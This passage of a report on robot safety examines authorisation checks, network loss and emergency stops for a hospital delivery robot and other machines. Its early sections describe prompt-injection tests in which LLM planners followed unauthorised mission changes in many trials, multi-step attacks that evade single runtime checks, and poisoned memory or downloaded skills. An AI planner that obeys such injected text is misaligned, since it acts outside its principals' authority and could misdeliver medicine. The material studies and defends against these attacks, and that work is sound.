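Chepuri and Srivastava prove that every action carried out under this rule is both authorised and safe, provided that each check gives the correct result. But neither check can make up for an error in the other. If the safety check misses the linen trolley, the mission check won't catch the mistake, because the pharmacist ordered the robot to drive down that corridor.

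The rule also blocks a legitimate delivery if either check wrongly refuses it. Suppose the mission check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate deliveries and the safety check wrongly refuses 3%, for unrelated reasons. Together they refuse about 5%, or about 25 of the fleet's 500 daily deliveries.

Checks can also miss a violation that develops over several steps. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an evacuation flight that obtains a protective medical marking, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to its cargo and then crosses. Each step looks acceptable alone. They combined checks on places, the order of events and the meaning of text. In simulation, no attack got past all three, but a substantial share got past any one check or pair of checks. A hospital robot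 might likewise be allowed to wait in the day room and to open its drawer, but not to open the drawer while it waits there.

### How often planners followed the altered mission

Chepuri and Srivastava tested how often planners would follow an unauthorised change to a mission. They gave two language models missions along with text that tried to alter the destination, the object, the permitted area or another part of the mission. The text came from sources that had no authority to make these changes. Half of the trials used prepared wording, and in the other half another model revised the wording after seeing the planner's reply.

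| Planner | Followed prepared wording | Followed revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

Altogether, the planners followed the altered mission in 109 of 240 trials, and the mission check rejected all 109 resulting actions. In the other 131 trials, the planners produced no unauthorised action, so the check had nothing to reject. Chepuri and Srivastava rightly don't count those trials as successes for their design.

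The planners' results are more informative than the check's perfect score. The check compares fields by a fixed rule, so once the program works, we learn little more from 109 rejections than from ten. A hospital that relied on the planner to ignore unauthorised text would have had a failure rate between 18% and 83%, depending on the model and the wording.

In a separate set of tests, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven unauthorised actions designed to pass the safety check. All eleven passed it, but the mission check blocked them. The mission check also accepted all seven legitimate actions in the set. These results confirm that safe but unauthorised actions exist and that the mission check can stop them. They don't measure how common such actions are, because the cases were chosen to be physically safe. Seven legitimate actions are also too few to measure how often the mission check wrongly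 refuses an action.

An early run exposed a weakness that signatures cannot fix. The mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but it left out that condition, a mistake a busy pharmacist could easily make too. The check therefore accepted an unwarranted return. It rejected the same action once the condition was added.

The study is a small preprint that examined only proposed actions, without carrying them out in a full simulator or on a robot. The test software also assigned the provenance labels itself. We therefore don't know how reliably a working robot could track where each value came from after an AI model has mixed the values together.

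Stronger planners may be harder to mislead. Zhu and colleagues put misleading notes, labels and screens in front of their robots. Without added protection, and excluding the two weakest models, these attacks succeeded only once in over 100 trials. But every message was an instruction to do something hazardous, such as putting a knife in someone's hand, so a model could have ignored it because of the danger and not because its author lacked authority. A polite notice about a closed nurse station involves no obvious danger, so a helpful planner might follow it, as a porter would.

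### When the station really is closed

If the notice is genuine, the robot is carrying medicine due at 14:30 but isn't allowed to take it to the new destination, Station 103. Under AuthGuard-R, the pharmacist signs a new version of the mission that names Station 103 and cancels the old version. Until then, the robot can take a few pre-approved actions, such as stopping, moving to a marked safe place or asking for help. Checking the signature takes almost no time, so the delay depends on how quickly the pharmacist responds.

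Suppose a hospital has 20 real closures and one false notice a month, and a new signature takes six minutes on average. The rule then adds two hours of waiting a month and prevents one wrong delivery. Most hospitals would probably accept that delay for medicine, but perhaps not for clean towels.

The pharmacist could avoid some of the waiting by signing alternatives in advance. For example, the mission might allow delivery to Station 103 if the ward's own system reports Station 101 closed. If the mission allowed either station without that condition, a false notice could still determine which one the robot goes to, which is acceptable only if both can properly receive the medicine.

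Another option is to let someone on the ward approve the change. *AgentCap* (2026) describes signed permissions that one software agent can pass to another. The new permission must cover the same action and resource, can't last longer or allow more uses than the original, and can be passed on fewer times. The pharmacy could use this scheme to give the charge nurse a one-use permission to redirect a delivery to Station 103. A permission for Station 101 would not work, because the station can't change when the permission is passed on. A verifier can check the signature without contacting the issuer, but a gateway must still check that nobody has revoked the permission or already used it.

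Similar defences for software agents give some idea of how far task completion might fall. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, in which one language model plans from the user's request and another reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. Software tracks where each value came from, so text in a document can't change a message's recipient, a change much like altering a delivery address. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest. But *ROPE* (2026) reports that PFI, another defence with fixed rules about trusted sources, cut the completion rate on one benchmark by two-thirds compared with an unprotected agent.

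The difference probably depends on how often something the agent reads on the way legitimately changes the job. That rarely happens with a delivery to a named station. A robot told to follow the instructions posted at each ward would be almost useless under the same rule, unless the hospital signed those instructions.

In Kekatos and colleagues' simulations, about four in five episodes with a refused action still reached a permitted outcome. A hospital should plan for the other episodes, because a patient may be waiting for medicine that the robot has correctly refused to deliver.

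### A recipe that arrives during the trip

The same reasoning applies to what a robot downloads from a shared knowledge base. A downloaded recipe can show the robot how to do an authorised job, but it can't add to the robot's authority. Suppose Station 101 has a new counter and the robot downloads a recipe for handing over packages there. The steps are to approach the counter, open the drawer and photograph the package as proof of delivery. All three are physically safe. The mission check accepts the first two if the mission allows handover, but it rejects the photograph because the mission doesn't allow recording.

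The robot should ideally find this out before it opens the drawer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes packaging each robot skill with a description of the conditions and permissions it requires, its risk and how to undo it. The robot could compare that description with its mission before starting. It would still have to check each action, because the description may be incomplete or false.

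Permission to download a resource also doesn't include permission to use it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes quarantining new resources and admitting them only if the agent's full set of resources, including the new ones, would fit its current authority. Checking the combination makes sense because a recipe for opening doors and a recipe for carrying medicine may each be acceptable, but together they could let a robot take medicine into a private office.

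Wrong information is harder to deal with. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a corrupted memory entry can misstate an object's location, a tool's abilities or a safety rule. If a downloaded map swaps the labels of Stations 101 and 103, the robot will drive to Station 103 while its software reports Station 101. Both the mission check and the safety check will pass, because the reported name is correct and the corridor is clear. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge this problem for a robot that mistakes its position. The hospital could guard against it by attaching a code to each station's desk and requiring the robot to scan the code before opening its drawer.

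### How much each check adds

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from construction machinery. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, simulated an excavator with different checks on its commands. Some commands sent it to an unauthorised place, and others broke a speed limit or entered a zone reserved for workers. Each arrangement faced the same 32 cases:

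| Checks in use | Ended at an unauthorised place | Broke a physical limit | Reached an authorised goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Mission limits only | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Physical limits only | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Each check stopped only its own kind of fault. The excavator also completed more authorised work with both checks, probably because it got a corrected command after a refusal, as it did in the team's digging tests. In another test, two small language models planned the work while exposed to injected text meant to redirect them. Out of each set of 30 attacked requests, the physical check alone let through 26 or 27 unauthorised commands. The two checks together let through no unauthorised commands and all the clean ones.

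Even with both checks, the excavator carried out all 32 further commands that fitted the mission's general limits but had no valid approval, for example because the operator had withdrawn it or someone had substituted a different motion. Heydari Shahna and colleagues prevented this by issuing a one-use permission for one exact motion and checking it again immediately before the machine moved.

In another test, the operator closed a dumping site while the excavator was already at work. Without further checks, up to 1.23 m³ of soil landed in the closed site. When the system rechecked the permission every 10 ms and stopped the excavator carefully, at most 0.33 m³ landed there. The amount wasn't always zero because some soil was already falling. The simulation paused the excavator while calculating each stop, so a real one might spill more. A medicine robot has less momentum, but it could also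 lose its permission while the drawer is open.

The excavator results are good evidence that the two checks do different jobs. They don't show how much each would add in a hospital, because the researchers chose how many cases of each kind to include. The mission check will add little in a hospital where nearly all bad commands are physically unsafe, and much more in one where most are physically safe but send the robot to the wrong place.

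To measure this, a hospital could first leave the safety check on and run the mission check for several months without letting it block anything. Staff would review every delivery it would have refused, to learn how often unauthorised commands occur and how often the check is wrong. If it wrongly flagged none of 3,000 legitimate deliveries, about six days' work for the fleet, the true rate of false alarms would probably be below one in 1,000.

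The second stage would use a real robot in a closed corridor, with dummies in place of patients. The robot would receive the same commands with neither check, each check alone and both together. The commands should cover every combination of safe or unsafe and authorised or unauthorised, and include false notices worded exactly like genuine ones. The researchers would count collisions, wrong deliveries and legitimate orders refused, and time how long the robot waits for a new signature when the station really is closed.

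## What a robot should do when the link is slow or lost

A command that was authorised and safe when sent may be neither by the time it arrives. Supporters of central control and remote helpers tend to want a robot to stop when it loses contact, because nobody is supervising it. Supporters of on-board limits reply that a robot with good sensors can operate alone for a while, and that a stopped robot is an obstacle. The right choice depends on how long the robot is out of contact, where it is, and what the remote sender was doing for it.

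### What half a second costs

The medicine robot needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s when its own scanner triggers the stop. If the decision comes over the network and takes a further 0.5 s to arrive, the robot covers another 0.6 m before it brakes:

1.2 × (0.25 + 0.5) + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 1.55 m

Better brakes can't make up for this. Doubling the braking force would save only about 0.23 m. Slowing down works better, because it shortens both the distance covered during the delay and the braking distance:

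| Further delay | Stopping distance at 1.2 m/s | Top speed that still allows a stop within 0.95 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 1.25 m | 0.94 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.55 m | 0.76 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.15 m | 0.53 m/s |

Designers have to plan for the worst delay, which can be far longer than the average. May Mobility's delay is usually no more than 140 ms, but its worst is 500 ms. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), one of the company's vehicles would travel under 2 m during the usual delay and 6.7 m during the worst.

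The simplest remedy is to let the robot's own sensors prevent collisions. Network delay then slows decisions such as a change of route, but it doesn't lengthen the emergency stop. This is harder to arrange when a helper is steering. If the picture reaches the helper 0.25 s late, the helper takes 1 s to react and the command takes another 0.25 s to return, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 1.8 m before it receives the command to brake.

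### How long to wait for a heartbeat

A heartbeat is a short message that a sender repeats at a fixed interval, so that the receiver can tell when the link has failed. Suppose the fleet manager sends one every 0.1 s and the robot brakes after 0.3 s of silence. Before braking starts, it travels

1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 m

Braking and the margin bring the total to 1.01 m, provided that the brakes respond at once.

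A shorter timeout would reduce how far the robot travels before stopping but cause more needless stops. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, three in a row go missing about once in 28 hours of driving. If it loses 5%, that happens about four times an hour. Real losses tend to cluster, for example in a lift or behind a thick wall, so a hospital should expect more stops than these rates.

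The robot could slow down when it enters an area with poor reception. At 0.6 m/s, it can wait one second for a heartbeat and still stop within 0.91 m, which is less than it needs at full speed with no network delay. It would therefore stop less often without needing more room.

Heartbeats can also arrive regularly but late. If messages have built up in a queue, the robot may receive one every 0.1 s although each is two seconds old. A timer that only measures the gap between messages will not detect the delay. The robot can detect it by sending a fresh number and timing how long the other side takes to return it.

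If a separate program sends the heartbeats, they can also continue when the planner, which makes the decisions, has hung. The planner should therefore have to contribute to each heartbeat, for instance by updating a counter.

### Why a delayed arm can start to shake

Delay causes a different problem when a helper controls an arm through a motorised handle that lets them feel what the arm touches. The helper pushes the arm against a surface, feels no resistance yet, and pushes further. When the force arrives, it throws the handle back. The arm retreats, again late, and the helper may push forward against a force that is no longer there, with each swing potentially larger than the last.

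The extra energy comes from the delay. Suppose the arm is holding a spring of stiffness K, and the handle moves back and forth by a distance A, f times a second. If the force returns after a round-trip delay T, the link adds this much energy to the handle's motion in each cycle:

energy per cycle = π × K × A² × sin(2πfT)

With no delay, the link adds no energy, because an ideal spring returns all the energy put into it. With a spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a movement of 1 cm once a second and a delay of 0.2 s, the link adds about 0.3 joules per cycle. The shaking grows unless friction and the helper's grip absorb that energy.

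Passivity methods prevent this by ensuring that the link never gives out more energy than it has received. Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced one such method, wave variables, in 1991. Instead of sending the speed v and the force F directly, the two ends exchange these combinations:

u = (bv + F) ÷ √(2b)

w = (bv − F) ÷ √(2b)

The designer chooses the positive constant b. The helper's side sends u to the robot, and the robot's side sends w back. Subtracting their squares gives

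u² − w² = [(bv + F)² − (bv − F)²] ÷ 2b = 4bvF ÷ 2b = 2Fv

Power is force times speed, so it equals (u² − w²)/2. For example, with b = 50 N·s/m, a force of 15 N and a speed of 0.1 m/s, u is 2 and w is −1. The power is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 watts, the same as 15 × 0.1.

This form is useful because u²/2 is the power travelling towards the robot and w²/2 is the power coming back. A constant delay changes when each wave arrives but not its size. At any moment, the energy that has entered the link and not yet come out is

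½ × the total of (u² + w²) over the messages still on their way

Squares can't be negative, so the link can store energy briefly but can't create any. If the arm, the surface and the human hand connected to it don't add energy either, the link won't make the shaking grow.

On a real network, the guarantee can fail when messages are lost or the delay grows. The receiver can replace a lost message with zero, which only loses energy, whereas repeating the last value might add some. A growing delay stretches the wave out in time, which adds energy, so the receiver has to scale the wave down.

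The helper also loses some of the feel. For slow movements, a rigid wall feels like a spring of stiffness b ÷ delay, and a freely moving handle feels heavier by b × delay, where the delay is one way:

| b | One-way delay | How stiff a rigid wall feels | Extra weight of a free handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 N·s/m | 0.1 s | 500 N/m | 5 kg |
| 100 N·s/m | 0.1 s | 1,000 N/m | 10 kg |
| 50 N·s/m | 0.05 s | 1,000 N/m | 2.5 kg |

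In the top row, pushing on solid steel with 10 N moves the handle 2 cm, so the steel feels soft. A larger b makes the wall feel harder but the handle heavier, and only a shorter delay improves both. The waves carry speed and force but not position, so lost messages can make the arm gradually drift out of alignment with the handle. Designers usually add a slow position correction to counter this.

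Even a stable arm responds late over a slow link. With a one-way delay of 0.1 s, an arm that touches tissue will press on it for at least 0.2 s before the surgeon's reaction can take effect, so the arm needs its own force limit. Many surgical robots have avoided the shaking that delayed force feedback can cause by returning little or no force to the surgeon, who then has to judge contact mainly by eye.

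### Safety messages over a network nobody trusts

Some safety functions have to communicate, such as a stop button on a wall that halts robots by radio. Certifying every cable, switch and wireless router between them would be very expensive, and the hospital would have to repeat the work whenever it replaced a router. Industrial safety engineers instead use a "black channel". They treat the whole network as untrusted and put certified software at each end to check the messages:

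| Fault in the network | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| It loses or delays a message | A timeout expires |
| It repeats messages or changes their order | The sequence number is wrong |
| It alters a message by accident | The checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, doesn't match |
| It delivers a message to the wrong device | The connection's identifier is wrong |

If a check fails, the receiver goes to its safe state, which is usually a stop.

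Suppose a robot receives ten safety messages a second, and interference corrupts one in 1,000. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted messages, so one would get through roughly every 14,000 years of operation. Real interference isn't perfectly random, so standards require a more careful analysis, but the margin is large.

None of this reliably stops a deliberate attacker. The checksum involves no secret, so a correct one shows that a message arrived undamaged but not who wrote it. Sequence numbers don't show who wrote it either, so the robot also needs authentication. Even with authentication, someone can make the robot stop by jamming the radio, because jamming looks like any other loss of signal.

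With a black channel, a dangerous network fault makes the robot stop. Stopping usually removes the danger on a factory floor, but on a motorway it may be the most dangerous event of the trip.

### Places where stopping is dangerous

| Machine | Usual fallback state | When stopping is dangerous | What it needs on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Stands still with its drawer locked | In a lift doorway, in front of a fire door, or in the path of a patient on a trolley | A map of places where it may wait |
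| Road vehicle | Pulls over, or stops in its lane if it can't | In fast traffic, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine | Enough sensing and control to reach the roadside |
| Drone | Hovers, then flies home or lands | At once for a fixed-wing aircraft, which needs speed to stay up; later for one that hovers, as its battery runs down | Navigation, a landing site and spare battery |
| Surgical arm | Holds its position until the bedside team takes over | When the patient moves, or when an instrument is pressing on tissue | Brakes, a force limit and a way to release the instrument by hand |

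The delivery robot has the easiest problem, because it can nearly always find a harmless place to stop within a few metres. But a VDA 5050 robot that loses its connection stops at the last released point, so the fleet manager should never release a route that ends in a lift doorway. It should release the routes into and out of the lift lobby together, so that a robot that enters can always leave without further permission.

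A drone that hovers while waiting for a signal uses battery that it may need to fly home. From 3 km away, at 12 m/s, the flight takes just over four minutes. The drone may also be unable to follow its route home if whatever blocked the command link is blocking satellite navigation too.

Freezing a surgical arm may not be safe, because the patient's breathing moves the body relative to the arm. Opening the gripper automatically could be worse if it is holding a bleeding vessel closed, and pulling the instrument out could tear tissue. A human at the bedside has to choose what to do, so the arm's main task is to do as little harm as possible until that person is ready.

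Cars can also stop for too long. Around a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July 2026, and some sat there until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Crowds and closed roads caused the jam, and there was no report of a lost link. But a car with an empty battery can't move even after the road clears and the link is restored.

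### The night the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

The most serious case of robotaxis stopping in traffic happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. More than 100 had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out.

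The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that people sat in the cars for nearly two hours. HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site, reports that one passenger told reporters his car drove itself to the roadside after about two hours. Police reported no injuries, though other accounts describe several rear-end collisions. A driver going 80 km/h who takes 1.5 s to react needs about 75 m to stop on a dry road, so a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous even to attentive drivers.

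There are two explanations for why the cars stopped. A commentary on the Chinese site ifeng Tech (2026) says that they lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimum-risk" routine that stopped them where they were. Carscoops (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data, and reports that about 200 cars were involved. NOWnews (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, gives much the same account as Carscoops but attributes it to a preliminary investigation, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters. Carscoops and NOWnews may be drawing on the same original report. Customer service told passengers that the network was at fault, but that is weak evidence, since staff may have said so before anyone had investigated.

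The two explanations call for different fixes. If the cars lost their link, they needed a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane. If engineers ordered them to stop, the cars needed to check whether stopping there was safe before obeying. In either case, pulling over before stopping would have reduced the harm.

Baidu could settle the question by publishing a cause, but had not done so by early September, FintecDaily (2026) reports. By then its robotaxis had been running again in some outer districts for about a month, after a four-month break. In the meantime, the government had reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

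A planned Chinese national standard would require a vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, ifeng Tech reports. S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* gives 1 July 2027 as the planned start date. The requirement seems right for cars on fast roads, although much will depend on what inspectors accept as reasonable handling.

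### Late answers in San Francisco

A car waiting for a human's answer is in much the same position whether the helper is busy or the link is down. Many Waymos were in that position during San Francisco's power cut. SFCTA reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis that day, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because Waymo had a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

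Even the corrected figure is bad, at about two long stops per car on average and at least 53 hours of standing still in total. It suggests that many cars started moving again and then stopped at another junction, so they had to decide what to do without an answer more than once on the same trip.

### When a satellite network fails or its owner restricts it

Remotely operated boats and aircraft often depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reported for Reuters that a global Starlink outage in August 2025 left uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California. Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing* adds that two dozen boats were out of contact for nearly an hour. The outage did little harm during a test on open water, but it could have led to a collision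 in a shipping lane or near rocks.

Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, which still allows up to 8.8 hours of outage a year. That could be over 31,000 one-second gaps, which a robot could handle by slowing down, or a single outage that lasts a working day. A buyer therefore also needs to know how long the gaps last and whether they hit every machine at once. A link that works for one boat may not work for 20. Futurism quotes a report on an earlier Navy test, which found that Starlink showed "limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

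A network's owner can also cut the connection on purpose. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that SpaceX restricted certain Ukrainian accounts on the night of 14 October 2026, without warning and at the request of the White House. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that drones then lost their signal at that speed, and that troops in one sector cancelled some missions. NV's information came from the press service of the corps concerned, and neither outlet gives the number of drones affected.

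No heartbeat or checksum could have restored those links. A second connection helps only if it belongs to a different company and doesn't share cables, satellites or power with the first. In a hospital, two wireless access points on the same power supply would both fail in a power cut.

### Stop, finish the job or act alone

Stopping requires the least from the robot's software. It is also the easiest behaviour for people nearby to predict, and it keeps a robot from continuing with an order that someone has tried to cancel. The problems it causes depend on where the robots are and how many stop at once.

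Finishing the last order works well when orders rarely change. Suppose the pharmacy changes one delivery in 200 during a 23-minute trip. The chance that a change falls within a given 45-second gap in the link is then about one in 6,000, compared with about one in 230 for a 20-minute gap. Stopping for every short gap would therefore delay thousands of good deliveries for each outdated one it caught. The robot can reduce the remaining risk by keeping its drawer shut on arrival until the link returns or a nurse scans a badge. Its permission should still expire at 14:30.

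A robot acts independently when it chooses something that nobody ordered, such as a new route, a parking place or a landing site. This gives the robot the most freedom when nobody can correct it, and its software may choose badly. But not acting independently can be worse, as it was in Wuhan's middle lane. The robot should have only the freedom it needs to reach its fallback state. For example, a car that has lost contact should have authority to pull over but not to pick up another passenger.

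The evidence so far suggests a different default for each machine:

| Machine | Most promising default | Data that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Finish the released stretch, then wait somewhere harmless | How long gaps last, where they happen, and how often the order had changed by the time contact returned |
| Road vehicle | Drive itself out of traffic, then stop | How often it reaches a safe place without help, how many minutes it blocks a lane, and how often it crashes while pulling over |
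| Drone | Follow a route home that someone approved before take-off | Battery left on landing, navigation errors without satellite signals, and how many people are near the landing site |
| Surgical arm | Hold still with limited force and hand over to the bedside team | Force on the tissue during the hold, and how long the team takes to free the instrument |

The delivery robot's row is the easiest to fill in, because fleet managers already log connections and orders, and a hospital would only have to match the two logs. The surgical figures could come from rehearsals on artificial tissue in which someone cuts the link at a moment the team doesn't expect.

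Road vehicles need tests that cut the link and check how the car falls back. Beijing's draft specification for closed test sites lists vehicle-cloud communication and minimum-risk manoeuvres as separate items, so a car could pass both without being tested on whether it pulls over when its connection fails. Tests on closed sites also involve few cars and little traffic. Baidu has records from about 100 cars that stopped on real roads on the same evening. If it published how many still had a connection, what command each had received and how far each was from a place to pull over, regulators would learn more about when a car should stop where it is and when it should pull over than from any test they could safely stage.

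## Who may stop the robot, and whether the stop can be trusted

According to one account, a stop command from Baidu's own engineers caused the Wuhan outage. If so, a command that normally makes robots safer left passengers stranded in the middle lane of a ring road. Supporters of local control want a stop that anyone can reach, because someone who sees a robot rolling towards a child has no time to find a login. But people can misuse a stop that is easy to reach. With a remote stop, the message may never arrive or may come from an intruder.

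### Three ways to stop

The standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. The last column applies them to the medicine robot at 1.2 m/s, leaving out any delay before it reacts:

| Category | What the machine does | The medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Halts quickly if its brakes close without power |
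| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Brakes over 0.45 m, then switches off |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Brakes over 0.45 m, then holds its position |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, because a switch that breaks a circuit works even when all the software has failed. It still needs brakes that close by themselves. Without them, the robot would roll 3.6 m before halting if it slowed at 0.2 m/s². A robot arm may also swing off its planned path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*.

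A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but it depends on the control software working for a moment longer. A separate timer can limit that dependence. Suppose the timer cuts the medicine robot's power one second after someone presses the button. If the software fails to respond to the button and keeps driving, the robot travels an extra 1.2 m before the brakes close.

Installers can often choose between categories 0 and 1. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets them set emergency and protective stops to either. Category 2 is more restricted. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stops in case of danger.

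Cutting the power can be dangerous when an arm is carrying something. Brakes may hold the joints still while a gripper that needs power to stay closed lets go. A box of saline that falls 1.5 m hits the floor, or someone's foot, at about 5.4 m/s. A gripper held shut by a spring keeps hold of the load, but staff need a way to open it by hand if it has caught someone's sleeve.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

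A humanoid on two legs needs power just to stand. Neura Robotics' 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal story. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases

80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 joules

Walking at 1.2 m/s, the same robot has about 58 joules of kinetic energy. If a stop made it fall, the fall could therefore release about eleven times that much energy. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injury from a humanoid, but few of these robots work close to people yet.

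None of the three stop categories suits such a robot well. A category 0 stop makes it fall at once. A category 1 stop brings it to a halt, but it then falls when the power goes off unless it has already sat or knelt. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but only if the software that may have caused the problem still works.

A study group of the engineers' association IEEE (2025) has suggested grading robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

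| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything |
| 1 | Applies brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby |

The higher levels are gentler but harder to trust, because more has to work. Level 0 needs only a switch, while level 3 needs working cameras, planning software and, if the main battery fails, a second source of power. Neura's approach is close to level 2. Its founder says the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Another company, Dexmate, avoids the balance problem by putting its robot on a heavy wheeled base.

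Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, built a stop that first checks whether the robot can still stop upright. They trained one program to bring a Unitree G1 humanoid to a standstill. Two others use the robot's posture and motion to estimate the chance that a stop will succeed and how close the robot is to an unrecoverable state. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if both estimates have been favourable in each of the last few checks. Otherwise its joints only resist motion, which softens the fall.

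In simulation, the stopping program kept the robot upright from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses taken from recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit was about 2 to 3 m/s. The check approved 3.89% of the stops that would have ended in a fall, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If those rates describe the same trials, the check also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, so a robot using it would fall quite often when it could have stayed upright.

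Near patients, it would be better to keep the robot out of states from which it can't stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) suggests using this kind of monitor before anyone presses the stop button, so that it can intervene while a safe stop is still possible. That might mean a humanoid on a ward never breaks into a run.

### A standard for robots that balance

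Existing standards mostly assume that a robot without power stays where it is. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 should fill part of this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. As of February, the experts working on it aimed to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt it in Europe.

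The standard won't cover a humanoid in a hospital, because it excludes medical robots and any workplace open to the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, including by remote control. ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots outside industry, but IEEE points out that ISO 13482 uses stability tests taken from wheelchair testing and doesn't deal with robots that balance themselves. A hospital that wants a two-legged robot as a porter will have to ask the manufacturer for evidence that no current standard describes.

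### Many may stop, few may restart

Stopping and restarting need different rules because a mistaken restart can do more harm than a mistaken stop. Restarting the medicine robot while someone is freeing its wheel could injure that person, whereas stopping it needlessly usually delays it by a few minutes.

A robot is safer when more people may stop it and fewer may restart it. Suppose five people are near the robot, and each independently has a 60% chance of noticing a hazard and a 5% chance of wrongly restarting the robot. If only one of them may stop it, that person misses the hazard 40% of the time. If all five may, the chance that they all miss it is about 1%. The risk of a wrongful restart is 5% if one person may restart the robot, but about 23% if any of the five may.

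Machine standards already treat starting and stopping differently. A stop must take priority over a start, and resetting it must not create a hazard, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*. Category 0 and 1 stops must also work in every operating mode. If a nurse has taken local control with her key, the network can no longer start the robot but should still be able to stop it.

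To restart the robot safely, a trained person walks to it, finds out why it stopped and looks underneath and behind it. They release the stop button, which should not move the robot by itself, and then press a separate start button. The robot gives a warning, moves off slowly and checks that its order is still valid, since the 14:30 deadline may have passed.

A camera is a poor substitute for checking the robot in person, because it may not show a hand under the chassis. When several people are at risk, each member of a maintenance crew puts a padlock on the machine's power switch, and nobody can restart it until every padlock is off. A hospital robot could similarly count the people who have stopped it and wait for each of them to clear it to restart.

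People must still be able to move a stopped robot. If its wheel is on someone's foot, locked brakes make the injury worse, so the robot needs a manual brake release.

### Whose command comes first

Stops don't need an order of precedence, because any valid stop should work whoever else wants the robot to move. Precedence matters when people disagree about moving it. For the medicine robot, a reasonable order is:

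| Rank | Who | Stopping | Moving and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital staff beside the robot | Always | May restart it after a safety stop, if trained |
| 2 | Remote helper | Any robot in their care | May steer during an open session, but not restart after a safety stop |
| 3 | Fleet manager | Any robot in the fleet | May assign work and lift its own traffic pauses |
| 4 | Manufacturer | Only for a fault in its model, through the hospital | No |

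Patients and visitors can also press the button, but they can't restart the robot. The robot's own limits still apply to everyone in the table. The remote helper ranks above the fleet manager because the helper can see through the robot's camera. The manufacturer knows the design best but ranks last because it knows the least about the corridor.

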